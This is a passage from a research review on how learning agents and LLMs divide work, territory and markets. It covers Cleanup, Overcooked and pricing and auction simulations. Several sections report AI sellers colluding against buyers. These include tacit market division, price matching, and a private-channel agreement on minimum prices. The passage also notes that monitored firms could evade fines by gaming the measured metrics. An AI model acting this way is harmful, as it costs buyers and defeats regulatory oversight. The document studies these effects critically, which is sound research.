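Other recent work on versions of the orchard game has found both fighting and restraint. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) gave agents a built-in concern for others and trained them for twice the usual time. The results barely changed in most settings, but in one the agents collapsed into beam fights, so conflict does not always lead to the recovery seen in 2017. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), about two agents harvested while the rest waited. This makes the apples last, but the waiting agents benefit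 only if they get a share of the reward or a later turn to harvest.

Agapiou and colleagues note that in orchards with defensible rooms, taking turns could yield as much as keeping private territories, with less inequality. They had never seen agents learn to take turns spontaneously, and they think it would require a lot of trust.

Some reports of territory in simulated worlds involve only one decision-maker. *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes workers in a strategy game that line up diagonally to seal off part of the map, and calls this "territory division". A single neural network chooses the whole team's moves, so the workers are not independent agents.

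### Crawlers that hunt for news

Programs can also divide a space when none of them can keep the others out. In *Centralized reward system gives rise to fast and efficient work sharing*, Palotai, Mandusitz and Lőrincz (2003) sent web crawlers, which they called foragers, to search a large news site. The results come mainly from about two weeks in November 2002.

A forager that finds a page with the current date sends it to a central program. The first forager to send a fresh item gets 100 points, but 1 point is deducted for every submission, so a forager that arrives second loses a point. The foragers exchange no messages. Each learns from its own net score which kinds of page are worth following. It also keeps a list of up to 100 promising addresses and starts each trip from one of the top ten.

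A separate tally determines which foragers survive. Each forager's tally starts at 100, falls by 0.05 for every submission and rises by 1 for every rewarded one. A forager dies if its tally reaches 0 and splits into two if it reaches 200. To keep its tally steady, a forager therefore has to be rewarded for one submission in 20. Together, the foragers were rewarded for about one in 13 (7,423 of 94,226), and their number grew from 2 to 22.

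Within periods of about 75 minutes, more than one forager visited only about 40 percent of the sites. The proportion was similar whether there were few foragers or 22. Even when two foragers passed through the same page, they usually took different routes from there.

As in the two-site game, a forager mostly hurts itself by searching where another has just been. Reading a news item doesn't use it up, so the foragers have no stock to conserve, but dividing the search can keep them from repeating each other's work. The operator also benefited, because the foragers found items sooner after publication as the experiment went on.

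The saving was far from complete. About 92 percent of submissions earned nothing, in most cases probably because the central program already had the item. A 75-minute window also misses foragers that covered the same ground a few hours apart.

Some of the separation came from the design. When a forager split, the program divided that forager's list of addresses at random between the two offspring, so they started with different places to search. The foragers also took turns on one computer, for about three minutes each. With 22 of them, a full round took about 66 minutes, so each got only about one turn per window.

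Palotai and colleagues did not compare these foragers with a group that earned points for every fresh item, even one that another forager had already sent. They also did not test randomly moving crawlers, which might likewise have overlapped very little on such a large site.

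## Simulated worlds: agents that take on different jobs

In Cleanup, another of the Melting Pot games, the work and the reward are in different places. Waste builds up in a river on one side of the map, and apples grow in an orchard on the other. No apples grow until the river is clean enough, and after that they grow faster the cleaner it gets. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning.

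A group therefore needs both cleaners and pickers, but each agent would rather pick. Suppose six agents play, one full-time cleaner lets 300 apples grow per episode, two let 500 grow, and the pickers share the apples equally. With two cleaners, each of the four pickers gets 125 apples and the cleaners get none. If one cleaner starts picking instead, it gets 60 apples (300 shared among five), and each of the other pickers loses 65. The remaining cleaner gets no apples whether it keeps cleaning or starts picking too. An agent could clean for a while and then pick, but the others would already be in the orchard when the apples appeared.

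Selfish learning tends to separate agents in the two-site game, but in Cleanup it draws them all to the same job.

### Sharing the apples

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) varied how six agents shared rewards by dividing them into teams and giving each agent its team's average reward. Each agent learned independently, from its own experience, without messages or assigned roles. They ran each arrangement eight times.

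| Teams | Each agent's reward | Most common division | Apples for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents on their own | Individual | Five pickers, one cleaner | Few |
| Three teams of two | Shared within the team | Four pickers, two cleaners | Most |
| Two teams of three | Shared within the team | Four pickers, two cleaners | Most |
| One team of six | Shared by everyone | Two pickers, four cleaners | Many, but fewer than with smaller teams |

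Different agents became the cleaners in different runs, so chance decided who got which job.

The earlier example shows why sharing helps. A cleaner in a team with two pickers receives (0 + 125 + 125)/3, or 83. If it starts picking too, every picker in the game gets 60 and its team's average falls to 60, so the cleaner does better by staying at the river. In a team of two, the cleaner gets only slightly more by staying (62.5) than by leaving (60).

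Teams of two also share the burden of cleaning less evenly than teams of three. Three teams cannot split two cleaners evenly, so one team has two pickers, who get 125 each while everyone else gets 62.5. With two teams of three, each team can supply one cleaner, and everyone gets 83. Radke and colleagues did find more inequality with teams of two than with teams of three, though less than among agents on their own.

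The worse performance of one team of six is harder to explain, since all its members shared the same reward. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, argue that an agent in a bigger team has more trouble learning whether its own actions helped, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. When an agent in a team of *n* eats an apple, its reward rises by 1/*n*, but the reward also varies with the luck of the other *n* − 1 agents. If their luck is independent, the effect of the agent's own apple relative to this noise is proportional to 1/√(*n* − 1). With five teammates, this ratio is less than half what it is with one.

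However, having at least one teammate can make it easier to learn tasks that are not themselves rewarded. In a simpler test, Radke and colleagues had agents move among four rooms, where visiting one room made a reward available in another. An agent on its own scored 25 percent of the maximum, because it got nothing for visiting the first room and failed to learn that the visit was worthwhile. Two agents that shared their rewards scored 67 percent. An agent in the first room could receive half of what its partner was collecting in the second.

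The 2023 study also used Cleanup, this time with a single team that shared all its rewards. Teams of two and four earned the most per agent, with half the agents cleaning and half picking. In the team of four, the cleaners also divided the river between them, one taking the top half and the other the bottom. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch, which added few apples.

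Crowding may explain some of the drop in reward per agent, since the bigger teams used the same map. The 2022 comparison avoids this problem because it always had six agents.

### Paying for unpaid work

A group can also get its river cleaned if the agents who benefit pay the ones who clean it. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, studied such payments in two games of their own. Each agent occupies a cell on a grid and has eight neighbors. Every round it chooses a job, usually the one that has earned it the most reward so far. At first agents receive only individual rewards, but then they also pay or fine their neighbors according to the jobs those neighbors chose.

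In the settlement game, an agent can hunt, forage, clean or serve as a soldier. A hunter earns 6 if enough neighbors also hunt, while a forager earns less but needs no help. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing directly, but a cleaner stops waste from building up in its neighborhood, and a soldier protects its neighbors' earnings from raids.

Without payments, all the agents became foragers. At least five neighbors would have had to try hunting at once to discover that it yielded more than foraging, and no selfish agent had a reason to clean or stand guard.

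Yaman and colleagues used a separate program to search for payment rules. It started with a random table of payments and fines between each pair of jobs and repeatedly made small changes. It kept a change if it raised the group's average earnings minus 0.2 for each rule, a deduction that favored short rulebooks.

In one setting, waste could build up until it canceled everything a hunter earned. One rulebook that emerged there had two rules. A hunter takes 1.45 from each neighbor that forages, and it gives 0.60 to each neighbor that cleans. If cleaners were spaced perfectly, each would have eight hunters around it and collect 4.8 per round, while each hunter would give 0.60 to one cleaner and keep 5.4. A cleaner that switched to hunting would earn 6 at first, but nothing once the waste had built up.

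In both games, groups whose agents paid each other came closest to the best arrangement a central planner could find. Agents that cared about their neighbors' earnings did better than selfish ones. In the groups with payments, agents doing helpful jobs also tended to divide up the space by spreading out, so their neighborhoods overlapped little.

The second game has a pasture that agents can graze greedily or considerately. They can also become workers, which earn nothing but can make the grass grow faster. Selfish agents all grazed greedily and soon destroyed the pasture. With payments, some agents became workers even in a setting where workers didn't make the grass grow faster, because each worker meant one fewer agent grazing.

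In two of the five pasture settings, searches rarely found a short rulebook that kept the pasture going. Only 4 of 30 searches succeeded in one and 7 of 30 in the other. The searches did better in both settings without the penalty for extra rules.

The agents in these games could not refuse to pay. A selfish hunter would prefer its neighbors to pay the cleaner, just as a selfish picker would prefer someone else to clean. The study shows which payments could sustain a division of labor, but not how selfish agents would start making them. In Janssen's resource experiments, where people could choose whether to punish one another, punishment alone did little.

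### Language models with different jobs

The agents in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams* started with no knowledge of rivers or apples. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to play Cleanup in groups of seven. Every agent received the team's total reward. The agents sent no messages and had no assigned roles.

Before training, the models could not play the game. One fired the cleaning beam in 96 percent of its 5,250 decisions and never turned to face the dirt. The researchers therefore gave each agent a menu of the actions possible at that moment, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. Ordinary software then walked the agent to the apple or patch it chose.

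With the menu and training, the team went from 0 apples to about 93 per episode. In the run whose roles the researchers examined, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. The eaters stayed in the orchard and the cleaners stayed by the river. (The eaters' counts add up to about 175, well above the team's average of 93, so they probably come from different episodes.)

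The seven agents began as copies of one model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change. The adapters started with different random values, and the agents chose their actions partly at random. In each round of training, the team made four attempts. Each agent then became more likely to repeat what it had done in the attempts that went better than average. If one agent happened to clean in a good attempt while another ate, the first became more likely to clean and the second more likely to eat. Over many rounds, these small differences could grow into separate jobs.

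The division collapsed when all seven agents shared one adapter. Training on cleaning and eating changed the same weights, and the agents came to behave alike. The team occasionally reached about 55 apples during training but soon fell back, and its best saved version averaged 0.1. However, Amir and colleagues found that agents sharing a network could still specialize if they could sense each other.

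The roles also disappeared when the agents kept their own adapters but wrote out their actions instead of choosing from a menu. All seven agents ate, and the one that ate most changed from episode to episode. The team still averaged about 60 apples, although its results varied widely, so a team can get a fair amount of cleaning and eating done without dividing the work. The researchers suggest that a short menu makes it easier for each agent to commit to a distinct set of actions.

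These comparisons come from a single training run of each version, and the researchers checked which agent took which role in only one run. They repeated the main training five times with each of four models, whose averages ranged from 60 to 106 apples. For three of the models, the results varied widely between runs. The agents also had some central help, because the software that prepared the menus could use information outside an agent's view.

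### High reward without teamwork

In the same study, pairs of agents learned to make soup in Overcooked, again with shared reward. In one kitchen, a wall separated the two cooks, but each could reach everything needed to make soup alone. After training, the pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode, up from 0.2. One cook spent 69 percent of its choices loading onions and also handled the later steps. The other waited 72 percent of the time, and the two never passed anything to each other.

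The researchers conclude that one cook did the whole job while its partner idled. But when they ran each cook alone, one delivered 4 soups and the other 2, which together is close to the pair's 6.8, so the second cook may have contributed more than its waiting suggests. Either way, neither cook needed the other, so the high reward did not depend on teamwork.

In a second kitchen, one side had the ingredients and the other had the pots and the serving window, so the agents could deliver soup only by passing onions across the counter. The trained pair delivered about 7.6 soups, which shows that the training method can produce coordination. But the layout determined who would fetch and who would cook, so the agents did not have to choose a division of labor.

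Reward can also understate coordination. Training seven agents on the orchard game raised the harvest only from about 77 apples to 98. But about 2.5 of the six patches survived to the end on average, whereas untrained agents had destroyed all six by halfway through.

### Dividing a search with messages

In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of identical language models that could message one another. In one task, four agents searched separate copies of the same maze for an exit. Each junction had three doors leading deeper, and the exit was in one of 27 rooms at the far end. One agent usually had too few steps to search the whole maze. If any agent found the exit, all four received a reward, which was slightly smaller when they used more text.

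Every agent saw the doors in the same order, so copies with the same habits tended to choose the same door. Without messages, the agents succeeded less often when the exit was behind the second door at the first junction, and much less often when it was behind the third. With messages, they claimed different branches and reported dead ends, and succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was. Messages nearly halved the overlap between the rooms they searched and raised the success rate from 70 to 90 percent.

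Before reinforcement learning, the agents practiced on scripted examples in which explorers announced their branches and reported dead ends, so they did not invent this division from scratch. That practice alone brought the success rate with messages to 85 percent. Reinforcement learning without it reached only 14 percent.

Jha and colleagues also tried individual reward, with different results in two tasks. In the maze, agents rewarded only for finding the exit themselves did as well as those with shared reward. The researchers explain that reports from the others help each agent find the exit. That gives agents a good reason to read messages but a weaker reason to send them, because only the first agent to reach the exit earned anything. They may have sent messages anyway to keep rivals away from a branch they had claimed, or out of habit from the scripted examples.

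In the other task, each of four agents knew one number, and the group had to list all four in order. With shared reward, the agents learned to announce their numbers once, and 93 percent of groups succeeded. With individual reward, announcing a number was like cleaning the river, because it directly benefited only the other agents. The agents increasingly waited to read the others' numbers first, many never sent their own, and only 13 percent of groups succeeded.

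Each version of the experiment had only one training run, so the exact differences could change with repetition.

### When strangers meet

The agents in these studies learned to work with particular partners. Suppose six groups of six agents train separately on Cleanup, and each group settles on two cleaners and four pickers. Someone then forms a new group by choosing one agent at random from each. If every agent keeps its old job, the new group has a 33 percent chance of having exactly two cleaners, a 26 percent chance of having one, a 9 percent chance of having none, and a 32 percent chance of having three or more.

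Even with the right number of cleaners, agents that trained separately can fail to divide the work. Suppose that in one pair, the first agent cleans the top half of the river and the second cleans the bottom, while another pair does the reverse. If the first agent from one pair joins the second agent from the other, they both clean the same half.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions as compatible if agents that follow them earn a high reward together. An adaptable agent can follow several conventions, depending on its partner. Some conventions yield higher rewards than others, so two agents paired for the first time may follow compatible conventions and still earn less than they could.

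To measure how badly conventions clash, researchers use the self-play and cross-play comparison that Hu and colleagues made in Hanabi. The gap is the average score with training partners (self-play) minus the average score with partners from other runs (cross-play). In the river example, if a fully clean river scores 1 and a half-clean one scores 0.5, the self-play score is 1, the cross-play score is 0.5, and the gap is 0.5. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) extends the test to agents trained with separately written implementations of the same method, because agents trained with identical code may have more in common than strangers would.

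The relabeling that narrowed this gap in Hanabi did not rule out all private codes. Hu and colleagues point out that agents could still use a color hint, whatever its color, to call for a particular move.

*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid specialized conventions fail with partners that use them. For example, an agent that treats both halves of the river alike may do well with another such agent, but if its partner always cleans the top, it needs to notice this and clean the bottom.

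An unfamiliar partner with a fixed territory should be one of the easier ones to work with, since it has already settled which part of the work it will do. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested learners in OvercookedV2 with scripted partners that kept mainly to one side of the kitchen, or to one set of stations such as the pots and ingredients. The learners were neural networks trained on records of other agents learning to cook with 80 trained partners. Their weights stayed fixed during the test, but they were supposed to adapt by reading the history of play.

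Both main types of learner mostly failed with the territorial partners. A correct delivery earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both types averaged zero. In the fifth they averaged −3.6 and −11.1 points per episode, and in the sixth 3.5 and 9.4, less than the points for one correct delivery. They generally did not improve over 100 episodes with the same partner.

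The learners scored 40 in four kitchens with a more self-sufficient partner, but agents that moved at random scored 35 to 40 with the same partner. The learners' high score was therefore little evidence of teamwork, as in the kitchen where each cook could make soup alone.

The scores of zero with territorial partners are also hard to interpret, because some of those partners were deliberately uncooperative. They blocked narrow passages, hoarded ingredients, stood idle or invaded the learner's side. Jing and colleagues combined results from these partners and the cooperative ones into a single score, so the partner may have caused some of the failures.

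Longer histories, larger networks and information about the partner's actions did not reliably help. The learners were still small by the standards of current language models, with at most 12 layers. Each could see only a five-by-five area around itself. To work with a territorial partner, they would have had to infer its territory from these partial views and do the jobs it left undone.

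## Simulated markets run by algorithms and language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs run competing firms and repeatedly set prices for their products. The programs came to charge more than the one-round equilibrium price. According to Lee's summary, they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

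Researchers still argue about what causes such prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) discusses one possible explanation, that Q-learners stop experimenting before they learn how profitable undercutting is. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learners that experimented enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing software.

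Calvano and colleagues' sellers competed in a single market, so they had no separate markets to divide among themselves. When Q-learning sellers can charge different groups of customers different prices, they mostly end up serving different customers from one another.

### Q-learners with customers to divide

In *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024, revised August 2026), Xu, Zhang and Zhao simulated two Q-learners selling to labeled customers. One buyer arrives each period, and both sellers see the buyer's label, which might stand for a location or a type of phone. Each seller sets a price for that label, and the buyer chooses the cheaper seller. The product costs nothing to make, so competition should push the price almost to zero. The sellers keep no record of each other's past prices, so they cannot follow a rule of punishing price cuts.

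With one label, the two sellers settled on the same price in all 1,000 sessions. With 2 to 16 labels, one seller had the lower price for 86 to 93 percent of the labels.

Those percentages overstate how much the sellers colluded, because a seller counts as having a label to itself even if its price is very low and only one step below its rival's. The share of labels that belonged to one seller and had a price above half of what the buyer would pay was 46 percent with two labels and 12 percent with 16.

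A division can last even if neither seller can punish the other. Suppose labels A and B come up equally often, and a seller earns 10 from every A buyer and nothing from B buyers. At a discount factor of 0.95, the value in its table settles at 105 for its usual A price and 95 for its usual B price. All of that 95 comes from future sales to A buyers, which the seller would make whatever it charged B buyers, but Q-learning credits it to the current B price. Other B prices may still have lower values from an earlier price war, perhaps 60, so the seller does not try them and never learns that undercutting its rival would be profitable.

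Xu and colleagues found that overall collusion fell as the number of labels rose, whereas in Bernheim and Whinston's theory extra markets cannot make collusion harder. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to profits from a few expensive labels, which also raise the table values of low prices elsewhere and so keep the sellers competing for the remaining customers. With four or more labels, the expensive labels tended to be those whose buyers would pay most. The main results also held when the sellers set all their prices at once and when they could remember one period.

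### Advertisers that avoid each other's brands

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) simulates two advertisers bidding to appear beside three search terms: their two brand names and a neutral term. An ad gets a click every time it appears beside the advertiser's own brand name, 60 percent of the time beside the neutral term and 20 percent of the time beside the rival's name. The value of a click varies at random between 1 and 2. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid for each click, or 1 if the other has not bid.

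Each advertiser's Q-learner chooses only which terms to bid on, and the bid always equals the value of a click. In any one round, bidding on all three terms is best whatever the rival does. Yet in 18 of 50 simulations, the advertisers learned not to bid on each other's brand names. Each then averaged 0.60 per round, compared with 0.30 if both bid on all three terms. If one advertiser then bids on its rival's brand name, it gains only 0.03 and the rival loses 0.33.

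These divisions kept breaking down and re-forming. Sooner or later one program found the small gain and took it. The other program's profits dropped, so that program went back to bidding on everything. Both then earned less, but their tables still held high values for staying apart, because the programs had last tried it when it was working. Eventually both returned to it at about the same time.

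On these figures, the search engine earns more when only a brand's owner bids on its name, despite the lack of competition. When both advertisers bid, each wins half the time, and the ad gets 0.6 clicks on average at 1.33 each, which yields 0.80. When only the owner bids, the ad gets one click at a price of 1. The auction ignores click rates, so when both bid, the space often goes to an ad that few people click. If the search engine multiplied each bid by the ad's click rate, the owner would win every time, even against a competing bid.

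Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycle disappears if the programs update every option equally often, for instance when the auctioneer reveals what each choice would have earned. The programs then learn to bid on everything, which in this example would undo a useful division.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms spread a budget across auctions, which is a different problem from the one Q-learners solve. So real advertising programs may not get into these cycles.

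Rival bidders could also divide a market by taking turns winning, as some of Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's pairs did. Banchio and Skrzypacz's *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) cites theoretical work on such schemes. The paper's Q-learners bid less when winners had to pay their own bids, but low bids alone don't show that bidders are taking turns.

### Two language models and two products

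Xu and colleagues' Q-learners took about five million periods to settle. The LLM sellers that Lin and colleagues studied separated within 50 rounds.

The study has two versions. The first used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and measured how unevenly each firm spread its output over the two products. The second used six models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and measured the HHI and the consumer surplus ratio.

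In the second version, two copies of one model each ran a firm that could make up to 100 units per round across all products. Each copy saw its own costs and up to 15 rounds of its quantities, profits and market shares, along with the market prices. It also read two notes it had written to itself, one for plans and one for insights. It then chose how much of each product to make and rewrote the notes. The copies were not told how many rounds there would be.

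In the showcase run, from the second version, the HHI reached 1.0 and the consumer surplus ratio was 0.726. If both products sold equally well, that ratio corresponds to about 62 units of each at a price of 69. This is close to the 60 units and price of 70 that two firms with costs of 40 and 50 would choose if they divided the products completely, so the division did leave buyers worse off in this run.

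Buyers did much better in most runs of the first version. With the same costs, both firms specialized in the product they could make more cheaply in all ten runs, and they did so more than they would have in the Cournot equilibrium. But in eight of the ten, dividing the market this way did not raise prices or profits. Each firm settled on about 80 units of its own product and 5 of its rival's. With 85 units of each product on sale, the price is 57.5, below the Cournot price of 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,438 per round, slightly less than the 1,444 it would earn in that equilibrium.

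Each firm could also use its costs to choose a product. Firm 1 could see that A was cheaper for it to make, and firm 2 could see the same about B, so two copies that both favored their cheaper product would choose different products at once. Identical robots facing two identical charging bays have no such difference to guide them. In the first version, Lin and colleagues gave both firms the same costs for both products, and the firms spread their output much more evenly.

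Division also appeared in the second version, with costs of 49 and 50. Such a small difference can still distinguish the firms, but it can't explain why each keeps to its own product. While one firm makes the monopoly output of its product, the other could earn about 300 by entering that market for a round.

### Did the sellers fear retaliation?

Lin and colleagues infer that the firms stay out of each other's markets because they expect retaliation. They base this on what the models wrote in their notes and on the clearest runs, in which firms did not return to a product they had given up. They did not test it by making a firm enter its rival's market and observing how the rival responded.

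The notes also mention reasons other than fear. In the note that Lin and colleagues present as a clear sign of fear, a GPT-4.1 firm planned to watch for its rival's return or retaliation. But the firm also wrote that the rival's product earned it only a thin, unreliable margin, and it planned to make even less of that product. Another GPT-4.1 firm advised leaving a product when too much supply had pushed the price below cost, which would be a reason to leave even without a threat from a rival.

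Overproduction also makes entry unattractive. A firm that enters with 20 units gains 200 in a round against a rival making 60, but it can gain at most 50 against a rival making 80. Where the firms settled on 80 and 5 units, the smaller producer was earning about 38 a round, only about 12 less than that maximum.

A firm run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered returning to a product it had given up, because its rival had cut production and left room in the market. This looks more like a response to current prices than what a firm held back by a threat would do. Lin and colleagues themselves call it competitive behavior.

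The prompt may also have affected the result. Lin and colleagues told the agents that making none of a product might be profitable, "especially when marginal costs are high". But they also told them that maximizing profit in each round was a way to maximize it in the long run, which gives an agent little encouragement to give up profit now to avoid conflict later. They also urged the agents to try changing their output by 15 to 20 units, which is about the size of the most profitable entry into a rival's market. An agent that tried this with its rival's product would have discovered the gain from entering.

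The sellers' notes are weak evidence of their motives. Lee cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what caused its action, and treats the notes in a similar experiment only as description. The sellers may have stayed out because they feared retaliation, because entry looked unprofitable or because they kept repeating a plan that worked.

### Fines and a written prohibition

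*Institutional AI* repeated Lin and colleagues' experiment in January 2026 and tested two remedies, a written prohibition in the prompt and enforced public rules. Three of the six pairings used copies of a single model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three combined two of these models. Each pairing played 15 times with each remedy and 15 times with neither, for 90 runs per condition.

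The researchers scored each run by how far it exceeded the Cournot equilibrium on two measures, the HHI and specialization. For two products, specialization is the difference between a firm's two outputs divided by their sum. A firm that makes only one product scores 1, and a firm in the Cournot equilibrium scores 0.27.

| Tier | Excess over the Cournot equilibrium | No remedy | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
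|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any, but below tier 2 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | Specialization over 25% or HHI over 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | Specialization over 75% or HHI over 50%, or both over 50% and 30% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | Specialization over 150% or HHI over 80%, or both over 100% and 50% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The mixed pairs divided the products about as much as the pairs of copies did. This makes sense if the firms were following their costs, since dividing the products that way would not require them to be otherwise alike or different.

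The written instructions prohibited coordinating output, specializing while leaving other products to a rival, and restricting production to raise prices. They also included a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms. On average, the prohibition made no reliable difference. Grok-4 Fast improved from an average tier of 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini worsened from 2.93 to 3.60. This is possibly because the same instructions required each firm to choose the quantities that maximized its own profit, and a firm that made only its cheaper product could think it was doing that.

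Under the enforced rules, a separate program checked the market each round for concentration, specialization, simultaneous moves and output that stopped varying. It did not change the firms' decisions. A flagged firm received a warning first, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend the firm for several rounds. A firm that went two rounds without being flagged could earn a credit toward a lower fine.

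The researchers reason that a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the gain. In this market, a firm gains at most 356 per round from dividing the products. The lowest fine on its profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it at least 57 percent of the time. The highest fine is the full 1,800, so an expected chance of 20 percent is enough.

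Average tiers fell for all six pairings, but the rules alone were usually not enough to make the firms comply. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. On average, the first sanction took effect around round 5.

The fines may not account for all of the improvement. Firms under investigation or penalty also read a notice every round with an instruction to "diversify across commodities", their current status and their number of clean rounds. The written prohibition came with none of this feedback. Testing the same notices without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines themselves.

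The tiers also have little to do with what buyers pay. The following table applies them to four possible outcomes at costs of 40 and 50.

| Each firm's output of its own product and its rival's | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus ratio | HHI | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (Cournot) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 100% | 0.54 | 0 |
| 40 and 20 | 70.0 | 1,600 | 67% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 | 67% | 1.00 | 4 |
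| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 134% | 0.89 | 4 |

Firms that make 40 and 20 units charge the full monopoly price but are placed in the mildest tier. Firms that make 80 and 5 are rated severe colluders, although their customers pay less than under Cournot competition. The program that imposed the fines used the same two measures as the researchers' score, so firms could escape both the fines and a severe rating by sharing the products at a high price.

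It is unclear from the profits how much buyers could have gained from the remedy. Without it, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run. The researchers quote a notice from round 25, so at least one run lasted that long. If all runs were equally long, the firms earned at most about 3,190 per round, compared with 2,889 in the Cournot equilibrium and 3,600 with a full division. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than they would have by competing, even though they were supposedly colluding. Total profit fell to 66,815 under the enforced rules, but partly because firms paid fines.

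Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested a remedy that acts directly on output. Firms run by LLMs chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. Prices rose to as much as twice the equilibrium level (the abstract gives "200% above", which would be three times). When the researchers made the few largest firms choose the most profitable response to recent market conditions, prices returned to that equilibrium level.

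The simulated markets had one product, but the same rule would break up a division of two products between rival firms, because each firm's most profitable response would be to enter the other's market. To check that firms were following the rule, a regulator would need to know costs and demand, which are much harder to find out than market shares.

### Two firms, fifty rounds and a prompt

Two firms with two products and opposite cost advantages have one obvious way to divide the market. With three firms and two products, either firms have to share a product or at least one has to go without. With more products than firms, there are many possible divisions. Lin and colleagues' results don't show whether LLMs could settle on one of these divisions without communicating.

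Fifty rounds is also a short time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two copies of a DeepSeek model took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion on price. Some firms that looked competitive after 50 rounds might therefore have begun to collude later, and some divisions might have broken down. In Lin and colleagues' runs, costs and demand stayed the same and no new firm could enter, but a real division has to survive such changes.

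The same DeepSeek model did not reach lasting collusion with a Q-learner. So although mixing LLMs from different companies made little difference in *Institutional AI*, pairing an LLM with another kind of program might, and experiments in which copies of one model play each other cannot test this.

Finally, the results of a prompted market depend on the instructions as well as the model. Lee notes that seemingly harmless changes in wording affected how much LLMs colluded in earlier pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues. Researchers would have to remove the hint about making none of a product, and try several other wordings, to find out whether the models would divide products on their own.

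### Sellers with and without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight AI sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. In one version, the sellers had a private channel for messages. In the first round, one seller used it to warn against a price war and wrote that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". By round 3, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

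In another version, the sellers could not talk directly but could see one another's prices on a public board. They matched prices to the penny, which Anthropic also describes as collusion.

Only sellers that could talk offered to divide niches. This may be because copies of a model match each other's behavior more easily than they differ. Sellers with identical costs have no obvious way to decide who gets which niche, but they can settle it with a message.

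The evidence is thin, however. Anthropic describes an offer to divide niches but not an actual division, and does not report how many times it ran the game. Matching prices also do not show collusion by themselves, since competition would drive identical sellers to the same price, close to wholesale. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how far above wholesale the matched prices were.

### Price leaders and undercutters

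Sellers of similar products can also divide roles, with some keeping prices high while others charge slightly less and win more customers. Lee found this pattern in markets of four firms run by small models from the Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families.

Lee tested four models in markets of four firms each. Four markets used the same model for every firm, six covered each pair of models with two firms per model, and one had a firm from every model. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The firms could see one another's past prices but could not send messages. Each unit cost 1 to make. The firms would charge 1.33 if they all competed and 2.05 if they acted as a monopoly.

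The firms' roles emerged with their first prices. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, before seeing what the others would do. DeepSeek firms opened at 2.74 on average and GPT firms at 1.87. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude firms rarely changed theirs. DeepSeek firms kept adjusting their prices, and GPT firms' prices continued to drift throughout.

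When two Gemini firms shared a market with two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. On Lee's profit scale, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level, the Gemini firms scored 0.59 and the DeepSeek firms 0.87. DeepSeek firms scored only 0.24 in a market of their own, because they often undercut each other until prices were close to the competitive level. They therefore gained a lot from rivals that kept prices high.

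The gap lasted because the leaders seldom responded to undercutting by lowering their own prices. After round 30, Gemini firms did so in the next round only 22 percent of the time, Claude firms 18 percent, and DeepSeek firms 31 percent. The undercutters could thus keep their advantage without any agreement.

The leaders still earned much more than they would have under competition, so leaders and followers both gained at the buyers' expense. But a firm in this market can gain a lot by cutting its price. If all four firms charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08, so a follower that takes too much can easily ruin the arrangement it profits from.

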